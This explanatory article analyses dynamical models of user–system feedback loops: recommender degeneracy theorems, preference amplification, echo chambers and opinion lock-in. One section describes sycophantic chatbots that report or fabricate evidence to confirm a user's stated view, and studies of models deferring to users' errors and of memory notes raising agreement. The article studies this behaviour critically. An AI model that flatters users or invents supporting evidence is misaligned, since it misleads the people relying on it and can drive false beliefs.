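# Dynamical models of feedback loops between one user and a recommending or advising system

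## What is a feedback loop between a user and a system that advises or recommends?

A recommender system is software that picks items such as articles, videos or products for each user of a platform, based on what that user did before. A chatbot that gives advice works similarly, since each reply depends on what the user has written. In both cases, the user's reactions shape what the system puts out next, and the output may change the user, who then reacts differently. This is a feedback loop, or closed loop. Since about 2018, researchers have modeled it as a dynamical system, using equations that calculate its next state from its current one. The early models deal with recommenders, and models of chatbot conversation date from 2026.

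Earlier research in two fields studied the two halves of the loop separately. Davidson and Ye (2025) point out in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* that most work on recommenders aimed at better predictions and paid little attention to how recommendations change opinions over time. Research on opinion change studied how people influence one another and left out the recommender.

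### The four parts

Each model needs four parts. The *user state* is the quantity that the loop changes, such as an interest or an opinion. The *reaction rule* gives the user's click, rating or message for a given user state and system output. The *update rule* gives the next user state from the present state and the latest input to the user. The *learning rule* turns the user's reactions into the system's next output.

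De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the user with an update rule, x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)), and a reaction rule, y(t) = g(x(t), r(t)), where x is the user state, r the recommendation and y the reaction at step t. The recommender has a matching pair of equations, and its internal state is whatever it has stored about the user. It cannot observe x directly and must work from y. Some models add detail to this scheme. For example, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also includes choices that users make on their own among items they already know about.

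*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) gives an example of this scheme, a news recommender. The user's state is an opinion between −1 and +1 on one issue, and every article is either for (+1) or against (−1). The chance of a click is one half plus half the product of the user's opinion and the article's position. A user with an opinion of 0.2 therefore clicks on an article in favour with probability 0.6 and on an article against with probability 0.4. After she receives an article, her new opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her present opinion and the article's position. Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and her initial opinion was also 0.2. An article in favour then moves her opinion to 0.28. The recommender records whether she clicked, compares the click rates of the two positions so far,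 and usually shows the one with the higher rate. With a small probability it shows the other one, which is called *exploration* because it tries something other than the current best guess in order to learn about the user. If the next article is again in favour, the chance of a click is now 0.64.

In this model, Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline is enough to influence the user, so her opinion moves whether or not she clicks. They assume this so that her taste for agreeable headlines, which affects only her clicks, can change her opinion only through a recommender that counts those clicks. In other models, a click raises the user's interest and a missing click lowers it.

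*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of conversation with a chatbot into four steps. Its example is a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe.

1. The user voices a view, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. Say she voices a doubt.
2. The chatbot collects two pieces of information. Each points to safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
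3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one, meaning one that validates what the user says whether or not it is true, picks the report that most strengthens the view she has just voiced, and makes one up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a statement by how much likelier the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false.

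If the user believes the chatbot is impartial, a report that points to danger multiplies the odds she assigns to danger by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, which raises her belief in danger from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice a doubt in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will support that doubt too. This creates a feedback loop even though the chatbot's strategy never changes and it uses only her latest message.

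### Where a chatbot adapts, and how fast

Commercial chatbots retain more than one message, and they adapt in several places.

The user influences the system fastest through the text of the conversation. A language model bases each reply on the text so far, so a user's claim can change the next answer without changing the model itself. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to users' factual errors is a by-product of this generally useful process. They added suggested answers to multiple-choice questions and varied the stated source of the suggestion. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a more credible source, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%, although half of the suggestions were correct. A model that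 defers less to the user may defer less to every source, so weakening the loop at this point may also make the model less responsive to credible sources.

Stored memory works over days to years. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024, which it wrote mainly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. A background process that compiles notes from past chats followed in April 2025, and a more capable version in 2026. Such notes can have a stronger effect than the conversation they come from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, gave GPT-5.2 the same synthetic chats either in full or as notes extracted by a commercial memory system. On moral questions that it otherwise answered correctly, the model switched to the user's wrong answer in 5.7% of cases with the full chat and 41.2% with the notes. On science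 questions the rise was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%. This is probably because the extraction step keeps the user's misconception and drops the assistant's objections to it. Memory also preserves corrections. Across the models tested, the rate of switching on moral questions with that memory system fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the correction during the chat.

Results from real chats are more mixed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversation from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. A memory profile built from those chats raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with users in personal advice by 45%, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Both experiments test how a system's replies depend on a user's history, but not how those replies then affect the user, so they provide evidence only about the learning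 rule, which is one part of the loop.

Retraining changes the model itself. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. For the April 2025 update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI withdrew that update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that such feedback had probably amplified a shift towards agreeable answers. Retraining can also be much more frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into training signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Since retraining pools many people's reactions, one person's reactions barely affect the outcome, and a dynamical model of a single user can reasonably treat the chatbot's parameters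 as constant. The timescales are still connected, because OpenAI may train on chats and saved memories when a user has left the relevant setting on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT* help page.

### What the user state stands for

Authors use several words for the user state, with different meanings. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines an *interest* as a number attached to one item or category of items. The number is large when the item attracts the user and negative when it puts her off, and it has no upper limit. A *preference* ranks one item above another. An *opinion* is a position on an issue, typically on a scale from full rejection to full support with neutrality in the middle. A *belief* is the probability a person assigns to a statement being true.

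Among interests, opinions and beliefs, only beliefs can be false. A person who is 99% sure of a false statement is mistaken, but no fact determines whether coming to love cycling videos is a mistake. Scale matters too, because an interest on an unbounded scale can grow forever, while an opinion or belief can go no further than the end of its range.

The mathematics also comes from several fields. Update rules built on weighted averages come from the study of opinion dynamics. In the French–DeGroot model, each person's new opinion is an average of their neighbours' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a lasting attachment to the initial opinion, much like that of the news reader in Rossi and colleagues' model. The learning rules of many recommender models come from bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player must divide attempts between the option that has worked best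 so far and options that might work better. The chatbot models draw on Bayesian accounts of how a rational person revises a belief.

### Settling, moving steadily, running away

The simplest update rule that shows how differently loops can behave is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b.

Here a is the multiple of the present state that carries over to the next step, and b is a constant push. A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives x* = b/(1 − a), as long as a is not 1. Each step then multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a, so that after t steps

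x(t) − x* = aᵗ·(x(0) − x*).

The table shows three versions of the rule, each starting from state 6. In the first and third, the value of b puts the fixed point at 5.

| Step | a = 0.8, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1.2, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.80 | 7 | 6.20 |
| 2 | 5.64 | 8 | 6.44 |
| 3 | 5.51 | 9 | 6.73 |
| 10 | 5.11 | 16 | 11.19 |
| 20 | 5.01 | 26 | 43.34 |

With a = 0.8 the state settles. The fixed point is *stable*: nearby states stay near it, and here they also move towards it. With a = 1 there is no fixed point at all and the state moves by b at every step. With a = 1.2 the fixed point still exists, but it is unstable. A start at 6 runs away upwards, slowly at first, and a start at 4 runs away downwards, reaching about −33 by step 20. (A negative a makes the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other, in swings that shrink if a lies above −1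 and grow if it lies below.)

The middle case is the normal one for a Bayesian belief. If x is the log odds, each of the chatbot's reports adds or subtracts the same amount, about 0.405, and the earlier evidence does not fade. Twelve reports in a row supporting a belief raise it from 50% to just over 99%. Jiang and colleagues, who solve this map in an appendix with 1 + k in place of a, dismiss the middle case because real interests would never match it exactly.

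The number a depends on both the user and the system. Suppose that a user left alone would keep 0.8 of her interest in a topic from one week to the next and add 1 from other sources. Her interest would settle at 5. Now suppose that a recommender responds in proportion to her interest and returns a further 0.1 of it each week. This raises a to 0.9 and the fixed point to 10. The returned share is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly a change in the user's state comes back to her through the system's response. With a loop gain of 0.3, a would be 1.1 and her interest would grow without limit. Once the gain reaches 0.2, her interest no longer settles at a fixed point. This is a simple example of a *bifurcation*, a change in the number or stability of fixed points as a parameter crosses a threshold.

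*Drift* is the distance that the user state has moved, and it needs a stated point of comparison. If the same user starts at 3 and ends near 10, she has drifted by about 7 from her start. Without the recommender, she would have gone from 3 to 5. Measured against that path, called the *baseline*, her drift is only about 5. A baseline can also use a neutral system instead of no system. Chandra and colleagues compare their sycophantic chatbot with the impartial one, which isolates the effect of sycophancy but doesn't measure the effect of talking to a chatbot in general.

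### Two fixed points and lock-in

When the linear map has a stable fixed point, every starting state leads to it. But a common worry about recommenders is that two similar people will end up far apart, and a model needs more than one stable fixed point to show this. De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple example. An opinion between 0 and 1 follows x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·r(t), and the recommender shows content with r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content with r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 move to 0.568 and 0.432 after one step, and to about 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty. The rule is the linear map with a = 0.9 for all users, but its fixed point is 1 for those who start above 0.5 and 0 for everyone else. The set of starting states that lead to a given fixed point is that point's *basin of attraction*.

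At the start, a single item of the opposite kind would move the first user from 0.52 to 0.468, across the line, and the recommender would then take her to 0. After twenty steps, moving her across the line would take seven such items in a row. She has reached *lock-in*, a state that the loop sustains against small disturbances. The example assumes that people engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that engagement is more complex, since people also click on things that enrage them.

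### Echo chamber and filter bubble

Two popular terms for these effects come from books about the internet and politics. Cass Sunstein wrote of echo chambers, in which exposure to similar political opinions reinforces what people already believe, and Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) described personalised selection that closes users off from other views. How common either condition is is a separate question from how it would work. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, an evidence review written for the Reuters Institute, found echo chambers much less widespread than people commonly assume and no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

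Jiang and colleagues define the terms more narrowly, to separate the user's part of the loop from the system's. An *echo chamber* is the reinforcement of a user's interest, upwards or downwards, by repeated exposure to an item or a category of items. A *filter bubble* is only the system's selection of limited content to show. To study the echo chamber alone, they imagine a system that has nothing to select because it always serves the same item. Under these definitions, either effect can occur without the other. A recommender may show the same five items for months to someone whose interests do not respond to exposure, which is a filter bubble with no echo chamber. The reverse happened in their simulations, where users' interests did respond to exposure. A recommender that picked items at random still drove those interests towards extremes, though far more slowly than recommenders that favoured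 what the user liked.

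## When does a user's interest run to an extreme?

Whether repeated exposure drives a user's interest to an extreme depends on how she responds to the exposure. Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions under which her interest becomes extreme.

In their model, the user has an interest μ(t, a) in each item a at step t, and exposure to one item never changes her interest in another. They measure how far she has moved by the distance

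‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = √( Σₐ (μ(t, a) − μ(0, a))² ).

Her interests *degenerate* if this distance grows beyond every bound. The degeneracy is *weak* if the distance exceeds every bound at some time but may shrink again afterwards (lim sup = ∞), and *strong* if, for every bound, the distance eventually stays above it (lim = ∞). Both definitions require this to happen with probability 1.

### What the two theorems require

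Both theorems concern a single item that the system shows forever. Interest in it moves by a partly random step:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + f(μ(t), ξ(t)),

where ξ(t) is fresh noise at each step. Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be a threshold μ∘ such that interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above the threshold, and some chance of falling when it is at or below:

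P(f > 0) > 0 for all μ ≥ μ∘, and P(f < 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ∘.

A technical condition also requires these chances to vary continuously.

The proof takes any band from −B to B. Inside the band, interest always has at least some small probability ε of moving outwards by at least ε. A run of n = 1 + B/ε such moves carries interest out of the band and has probability at least εⁿ. However small that probability is, the run happens eventually because the system shows the item forever.

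Because these conditions put no lower limit on the chance of an outward move, they also hold for interests that the user's own dynamics keep pulling back. One example is the settling rule x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + 1, which has a fixed point of 5, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3 added at each step. The state then hovers around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It eventually passes every bound, but it passes 10 only about once in 10²³ steps, and any higher bound even more rarely. The rule is therefore weakly degenerate, although an observer would never see the user's interest run away. Jiang and colleagues' claim that interest degenerates under very mild conditions is true only of the weak form.

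Theorem 2 gives conditions for strong degeneracy, which is what people usually mean by runaway. It adds two requirements. No single step may exceed some fixed size, and the average step must point outwards by more than a constant ε > 0 once interest is far from zero:

E[f] > ε for all sufficiently large μ, and E[f] < −ε for all sufficiently negative μ.

Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. In the proof, the average push adds up in proportion to time, while the noise grows more slowly. A walk that gets far enough out therefore has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, it has the same chance the next time it gets that far out.

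The general theory of random walks confirms that runaway depends on the direction of the average step. *Non-homogeneous random walks on a half strip with generalized Lamperti drifts* (Lo and Wade, 2015) classifies walks on the non-negative numbers. Under mild conditions, a walk whose average step approaches a positive constant far out escapes to infinity. If the constant is negative, the walk keeps returning, and the average time between returns is finite. The paper's results also show that Theorem 2 assumes more than is necessary for runaway. An average outward step that shrinks with distance x as c/x is enough if 2c is larger than the average squared step.

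### Half of the simulated items do not run away

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at μ = 0, 73% at μ = 1 and 95% at μ = 3. A click changes her interest in the item by δ, and not clicking changes it by −δ. They draw each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. They state that, by Theorem 2, her interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity.

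This is wrong for about half of the items. The average step is

δ·φ(μ) − δ·(1 − φ(μ)) = δ·(2φ(μ) − 1).

The bracket has the same sign as the user's interest. If δ is positive, the average step points away from zero and approaches ±δ when interest is far from zero, so Theorem 2 applies as long as the system keeps showing the item. If δ is negative, the average step points back towards zero. Each click then makes the user slightly less interested and each refusal slightly more interested, as with someone who has had enough of a topic for now. Theorem 1 still holds, but the drift condition of Theorem 2 fails. At δ = −0.01, interest eventually fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the user clicks roughly half the time.

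Interest in an item with a positive δ can run upwards or downwards, depending mostly on where it starts. At δ = 0.01, an interest that starts at 0.2 runs upwards about 98% of the time. One that starts at −0.2 almost always runs downwards, and one that starts at zero is equally likely to do either. Since Jiang and colleagues draw the starting interests from −1 to 1, chance determines the direction for only a minority of items.

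The mistake doesn't overturn their main result. The distance ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ covers all items together, so it goes to infinity if the system keeps showing even one item with a positive δ. But the simulation doesn't support the stronger claim that exposure makes every interest extreme, because the range they chose produces many items for which exposure makes interest less extreme.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, reran the model with steps between 0 and 0.01, so that no item pulled interest back, and then added zero-mean random noise to the user's interests. Interest still ran to an extreme under all four recommenders they tried, though more slowly as the noise increased. A small chance of losing interest altogether had a much larger effect. If the user has a 1% chance at each step of starting afresh with a new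 random interest, the average gain is at most about 0.5 by their formula. Theorem 1 still holds in this case, because a long enough stretch without a fresh start will carry interest past any bound.

### How the recommender changes the speed

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders on a pool of 100 items. Each showed five items per step for 5,000 steps, and the authors averaged the results over 30 runs. From the fastest degeneracy to the slowest, the order was:

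1. The *optimal oracle* knows every item's δ and shows the five items with the largest.
2. The *oracle* knows the user's current interests and shows the five items she likes most.
3. *Thompson sampling* counts clicks and misses for each item, draws a click rate at random from those that fit the counts, and shows the five items with the highest draws.
4. *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, ranks items by observed click rate plus a bonus that is larger for items it has shown less often. It tries every unseen item first.
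5. The *random* recommender ignores what the user does.

An accurate recommender speeds up degeneracy because it shows fewer items more often. The oracle shows what the user already likes, so she probably clicks, and the click raises an interest that was already high. The random recommender picks from the whole pool, so each item appears in only one step out of twenty.

Once an interest has run far from zero, it grows by about δ with every showing, so we can estimate the long-run speeds. The total distance grows per step by about 0.021 for the optimal oracle, 0.013 for the oracle, and 0.002 for the random recommender. The oracle is slower than the optimal oracle because it settles on five items that happened to start high, and their δ averages only half the maximum. The figure for the random recommender counts only the items with a positive δ, whereas the formula that Jiang and colleagues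 give counts all 100 items and yields 0.003.

The paper also describes the optimal oracle as the recommender that collects the most clicks in the long run. This can't be right in general, because the oracle chooses items by δ alone. If a user starts out disliking an item with a large δ, her interest in it will usually fall until she never clicks on it. The paper's plots show this recommender driving interests both up and down.

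Exploration can speed up or slow down degeneracy, depending on whether the system exploits what it finds. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's ranking, interests degenerated faster. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the same five items once its first top five is established. With a little noise, it occasionally shows other items, and those with a larger δ climb into the top five and stay there. More noise spreads recommendations across many items and slows degeneracy. Among the learning recommenders, interests degenerated most slowly under UCB, which explores heavily, and a large pool slowed the process further. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps just to show each item once. In a fixed pool, exploration and pool size affect only the speed of degeneracy, but a pool that keeps growing can stop it under some recommenders.

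### Clicks level off while interest keeps growing

The user's behaviour stops changing early, while the distance that defines degeneracy keeps growing in proportion to time. The table gives the average path of her interest, ignoring chance, for an item with δ = 0.01 that the system shows at every step. Her interest starts at 0.5.

| Showings | Interest | Click probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
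| 200 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 500 | 3.7 | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 99.98% |
| 5,000 | 48.6 | practically 100% |

Between showings 1,000 and 5,000, interest grows almost sixfold, but the click probability rises by less than 0.02 percentage points. Almost all of the change in click probability happens in the first few hundred showings. Jiang and colleagues remark that their theorems also apply to a bounded quantity if one first stretches its scale to infinite length. On a bounded scale such as click probability, strong degeneracy means that the user approaches always clicking or never clicking.

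For this reason, the speed of degeneracy is hard to compare with anything measurable. Two recommenders may differ tenfold in long-run speed while their users click identically. It would be more useful to compare how many showings each recommender needs to raise a click probability from, say, 60% to 95%.

### A recommender that learns from similar items

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, raise two objections to this account. The theory assumes that the system shows each item infinitely often, without describing how a recommender would choose it. It also treats items as unrelated, so a click on one cycling video gives no information about the user's interest in another, whereas most recommenders rely on such similarities. The first objection applies to the theorems but not to the simulation, where five specific algorithms choose the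 items. The second applies to both, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation.

The alternative model uses *matrix factorisation*, a standard method that describes users and items by short lists of numbers. Each item has a fixed feature vector x, whose entries might stand for genre, length or language. The system keeps a vector u that estimates how much the user values each feature. The item's score is s = uᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries, and the predicted probability that she will like the item is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

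The system chooses what to show by *softmax*, a rule that turns scores into probabilities:

f(x) = e^(β·s(x)) / Σ e^(β·s(x′)),

where the sum runs over all items x′. The parameter β determines how strongly the system favours high scores. With β = 1, an item with a score of 1 is 2.7 times as likely to appear as an item with a score of 0, and with β = 2 it is 7.4 times as likely. A very high β amounts to always showing the top item.

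The user's reaction depends on a *drift function*,

r(z) = K·z·e^(−z²), with K ≈ 2.33,

where K scales the function so that its values lie between −1 and 1. Drift has the same sign as the score. It is strongest at scores of about ±0.71 and fades quickly beyond that, since people with firm opinions have little room to move. The true probability that she likes an item is the system's prediction plus a correction:

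π(x) = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and α is 1 minus the probability, or 0 if the score is negative. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.71, the system predicts a probability of 67%, but the true probability is about 83%. At a score of 3, the system predicts 95%, and the correction adds only 0.002 percentage points.

The user's preferences are therefore always slightly more extreme than the system predicts. After each reaction, the system adjusts u by gradient descent, a standard method, to reduce its prediction error. This makes its predictions more extreme, and her preferences again lie slightly beyond them.

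In this arrangement, the user's preferences don't exist apart from the system's estimate, a limitation that Kalimeris and colleagues do not discuss. If u is zero because the system has no information about her, she likes every item with a probability of exactly 50%, whatever her history. If the system's initial estimate is wrong, her true tastes still lie close to it. The model can't represent an estimate that is far from the user's true tastes, so it can't separate a change in the user from a change in the estimate.

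### Why the preference vector always grows

On average, one step changes the system's vector to

u(t+1) = u(t) + η·Σ f(x)·γ·α·r(s)·x,

where η is the learning rate, which determines how far the system moves in response to an error. Since r(s) is the score times a positive number, and the score is xᵀu, this is the same as

u(t+1) = (I + Σ c(x)·x·xᵀ)·u(t), with every c(x) > 0,

where I is the identity matrix.

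Kalimeris and colleagues derive three lemmas from this formula. The first two assume that the items vary along every feature, so that no direction of taste is missing from the catalogue. By Lemma 1, u = 0 is the only fixed point, because at any other u at least one item has a non-zero score and its drift moves the vector. By Lemma 2, the norm ‖u‖, or length, of u increases at every step from any start other than zero. The dot product of the added vector and u is Σ c(x)·(xᵀu)², which is positive, so the added vector points at least partly in the direction of u and makes it longer. Zero is therefore not asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby states do not return to it.

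Lemma 3 is the stronger claim that, if the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled (XXᵀ = I, where X is the matrix of item vectors), each item's non-zero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero at each step. The proof also replaces XᵀX with the identity matrix, which is valid only if there are exactly as many items as features. Real catalogues have far more items than features, and the lemma can then fail. For example, suppose three items with two features are arranged at equal angles around a circle, scaled as the lemma requires, and have scores of 0.05, −1 and 0.95. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1, the first score falls from 0.05 to about 0.03 in one step, because the effect of the well-liked third item outweighs the first item's own drift. Under the lemma's assumption, the sum of all squared scores equals ‖u‖², so the scores do grow as a group, but individual lukewarm preferences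 can shrink or change sign.

The simulations are consistent with the weaker conclusion. Kalimeris and colleagues ran 200 steps with 100,000 artificial items, and 750 steps with vectors fitted to real film and song ratings, using 50 users from each ratings dataset. All runs used 15 features. In every case the norm of u rose, and the average predicted probability moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for items with negative scores. Recommendations also concentrated on the items that best matched the initial vector, and did so faster when β was higher. Greater user sensitivity γ strengthened all these effects.

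When the system learned from random batches of 30 items instead of from the average over all items, the norm still rose, but the narrowing of recommendations was less evident and varied widely from run to run. The real ratings supply only the starting vectors. The assumed drift function generates everything afterwards, so the results can't show that film viewers drift in this way.

### How far the vector gets

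The score can rise at every step and still rise very little, because the drift function contains the factor e^(−z²), which falls extremely fast as the score grows. In a catalogue with one item and one feature, with γ = 0.5, a constant learning rate of 1 and a starting score of 0.3, the score takes the following number of steps to reach each value.

| Score | Steps needed (approx.) | Predicted probability of liking the item |
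|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 73% |
| 2 | 50 | 88% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 95% |
| 4 | 12.5 million | 98% |
| 5 | 170 billion | 99.3% |

The score eventually passes every bound, but if a user sees the item a hundred times a day, it would take more than 300 years to rise from 3 to 4. In Jiang and colleagues' model, interest keeps growing by about δ per showing, however large it already is. The two papers reach similar-sounding conclusions about runaway, but they predict very different amounts of drift.

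With many different items, the norm grows faster at first. Items about which the user is lukewarm have scores near zero, where drift is still noticeable, so they keep lengthening the vector. As the scores of her favourites rise, however, softmax shows the lukewarm items less and less often, while drift towards the favourites has almost disappeared. If the catalogue is finite and for every possible taste at least one item has a positive score, the norm eventually grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps. On the artificial data, a higher β made recommendations narrow faster but made the norm grow more slowly, probably because the system then showed mainly favourites, towards which the user had almost stopped drifting.

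Kalimeris and colleagues describe the norm as clearly diverging in their simulations. But a curve still rising after 200 or 750 steps can't establish divergence, because slow unlimited growth and growth towards a ceiling look alike over so short a period. In one case in their appendix, the user began with very high scores for a rare group of items. Recommendations were concentrated on that group from the start, and in the larger models the vector hardly moved.

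Whether a user's interest runs to an extreme also depends on the learning rate. The paper's lemmas hold for any sequence of learning rates, as it states, but this generality weakens what follows from them. Suppose the learning rate starts at 1 and halves at every step, so that the rates add up to 2. In the single-item example, one step can move the score by at most about 0.17 times the learning rate, so a score that starts at 0.3 rises forever but never reaches 0.65. With such rates, zero is a stable fixed point in the sense that nearby states stay near it, although they never return to it. Yet the paper's introduction says that no stable fixed point exists. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, says that there is no fixed point at all, although Lemma 1 proves that there is one. The authors list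 how fast the norm grows as a key open question.

The norm also does not measure everything people worry about, such as a change in what a user likes best. Doubling her preference vector u doubles every score but leaves the ranking of items the same. What she likes best can change only if the vector turns, and none of the three lemmas limits how far it turns.

Both models also lack a lasting pull back towards the user's original interests. Two of the Facebook researchers who developed the matrix factorisation model later added one. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), each new profile is a weighted average of the current profile, the item the user has just chosen and an inherent profile that never changes. An average cannot lie outside the range of the values it averages, so with a finite catalogue the profile stays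 within fixed limits however long the loop runs.

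## When does the loop settle, and how far from the start?

A loop can settle if something keeps pulling the user back. In Rossi and colleagues' model of a news reader, her lasting attachment to her initial opinion does this. After each article, her opinion becomes

o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t), with α + β + γ = 1.

Here o(t) is the user's opinion at step t, and p(t) is the article's position, +1 or −1. Her initial opinion o₀ acts as a fixed *prejudice* with weight α, while β stands for memory and γ for the influence of the latest article. The recommender explores with probability ε by showing the position with the lower click rate so far.

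### Two end points

Suppose that articles in favour have the higher click rate and keep it. The average position of the articles is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. The reader's average opinion follows the linear map x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b, with a = β and b = α·o₀ + γ(1 − 2ε). Its fixed point is b/(1 − β), and since 1 − β = α + γ, her average opinion settles at

o₊ = (α·o₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

If articles against keep the lead, the same steps give

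o₋ = (α·o₀ − γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

If the recommender picks at random, ε = ½ and the average opinion settles at α·o₀/(α + γ), midway between the two end points. Each end point lies γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ) from this neutral baseline, a distance Rossi and colleagues call the *opinion distortion*.

One of their simulations uses α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.70, ε = 0.05 and a starting opinion of o₀ = 0.30. The reader's opinion settles near 0.60 if articles in favour lead and near −0.30 if articles against lead. With random articles it settles near 0.15, so the distortion is 0.45 either way. However, her opinion moves 0.30 from its starting point in the first case and 0.60 in the second. The random recommender also moves it, from 0.30 to 0.15, because an even mix of articles pulls everyone towards zero.

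The memory weight β enters the two end points only through the sum α + γ, so for a given ratio of γ to α, it affects only how fast the reader's average opinion approaches its end point. With β = 0.70, the remaining distance shrinks by 30% with each article, and less than 3% of it is left after ten. Only the average settles, because each new article still moves the reader a little. Her opinion keeps fluctuating around 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

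The derivation assumes that one side leads throughout. It also ignores a small effect that arises because a side's continued lead is evidence about the reader's past opinions. This matters only early on, while the lead can easily change, and the simulated opinions cluster closely around the two formulas.

### How early luck picks the side

A side can keep its lead only if the reader ends up preferring it. At an average opinion of ō, she clicks on a share (1 + ō)/2 of the articles in favour and (1 − ō)/2 of the articles against. The difference is ō itself, so articles in favour stay ahead only if o₊ is positive, and articles against only if o₋ is negative. Both outcomes are possible when

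|o₀| ≤ (γ/α)(1 − 2ε).

At exactly this limit, one of the end points is zero and gives its side no advantage. In the example the limit is 0.9, so even a reader who starts at 0.8 can end up slightly on the other side, at −0.05. When Rossi and colleagues gave prejudice more weight, with α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, the limit fell to 0.45. They ran 1,000 simulations for each starting opinion, and the range in which both outcomes occurred matched the formula well.

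The recommender begins by showing one article of each kind in random order. For the reader who starts at 0.30, the probability that articles in favour lead after these two steps is about 41%, and the probability that articles against lead is about 13%. Otherwise the two sides are tied. Suppose that, by chance, she clicks on the article against and skips the other. The recommender then shows articles against 95% of the time, and within two more steps her average opinion is below zero. From then on she prefers articles against. The recommender takes twenty steps on average to show her another article in favour, and by then her opinion has usually changed.

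The leading side can still change early on, because the recommender has little data on the trailing side. After 100 steps it has shown that side only about five times. In one of the published simulations, articles against dominated at first, but articles in favour dominated in the end. A lead that runs against the reader's prejudice is also easier to lose, because her click rates on the two sides are closer together. They are 65% and 35% at an opinion of −0.30, compared with 80% and 20% at 0.60. After 1,000 steps the recommender has shown the trailing side about fifty times, and a reversal is very unlikely in either case.

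This lock-in depends more on the recommender's click records than on the reader's memory. If the recommender switched to random articles, her average opinion would return to within 0.02 of the baseline after ten steps.

### Why clicks and distortion rise together

When articles in favour lead, the long-run click rate is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)·o₊,

which is 77% in the example. If articles against lead, it is 63.5%, and random articles always get 50%. The table shows how the outcome for the same reader depends on ε.

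| ε | Opinion, articles in favour lead | Click rate | Opinion, articles against lead | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 81.4% | −0.34 | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77.0% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 63.5% | −0.15 | 54.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 57.0% | −0.05 | 51.0% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 52.5% | not possible | – |

There is a bifurcation at ε = 0.35, beyond which the second end point no longer exists and articles in favour always win in the long run.

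More exploration reduces the distortion but also lowers the click rate, because the click rate depends on both how well the recommender matches the reader's opinion and how extreme that opinion is. An extreme reader is easier to predict. If the reader's opinion had stayed at the baseline of 0.15, showing her articles in favour 95% of the time would have raised the click rate by about 7 percentage points above 50%. The actual rise is 27 points, and the other 20 points, about three quarters of the gain, occur only because her opinion has moved.

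If the recommender shows mostly articles against, its whole gain comes from the change in her opinion. Had her opinion stayed at the baseline, this mix would have gotten fewer clicks than random choice. The recommender would also have gained 13.5 points more by showing mostly articles in favor, but its occasional trials can't reveal this because they measure her preferences after it has already changed her opinion.

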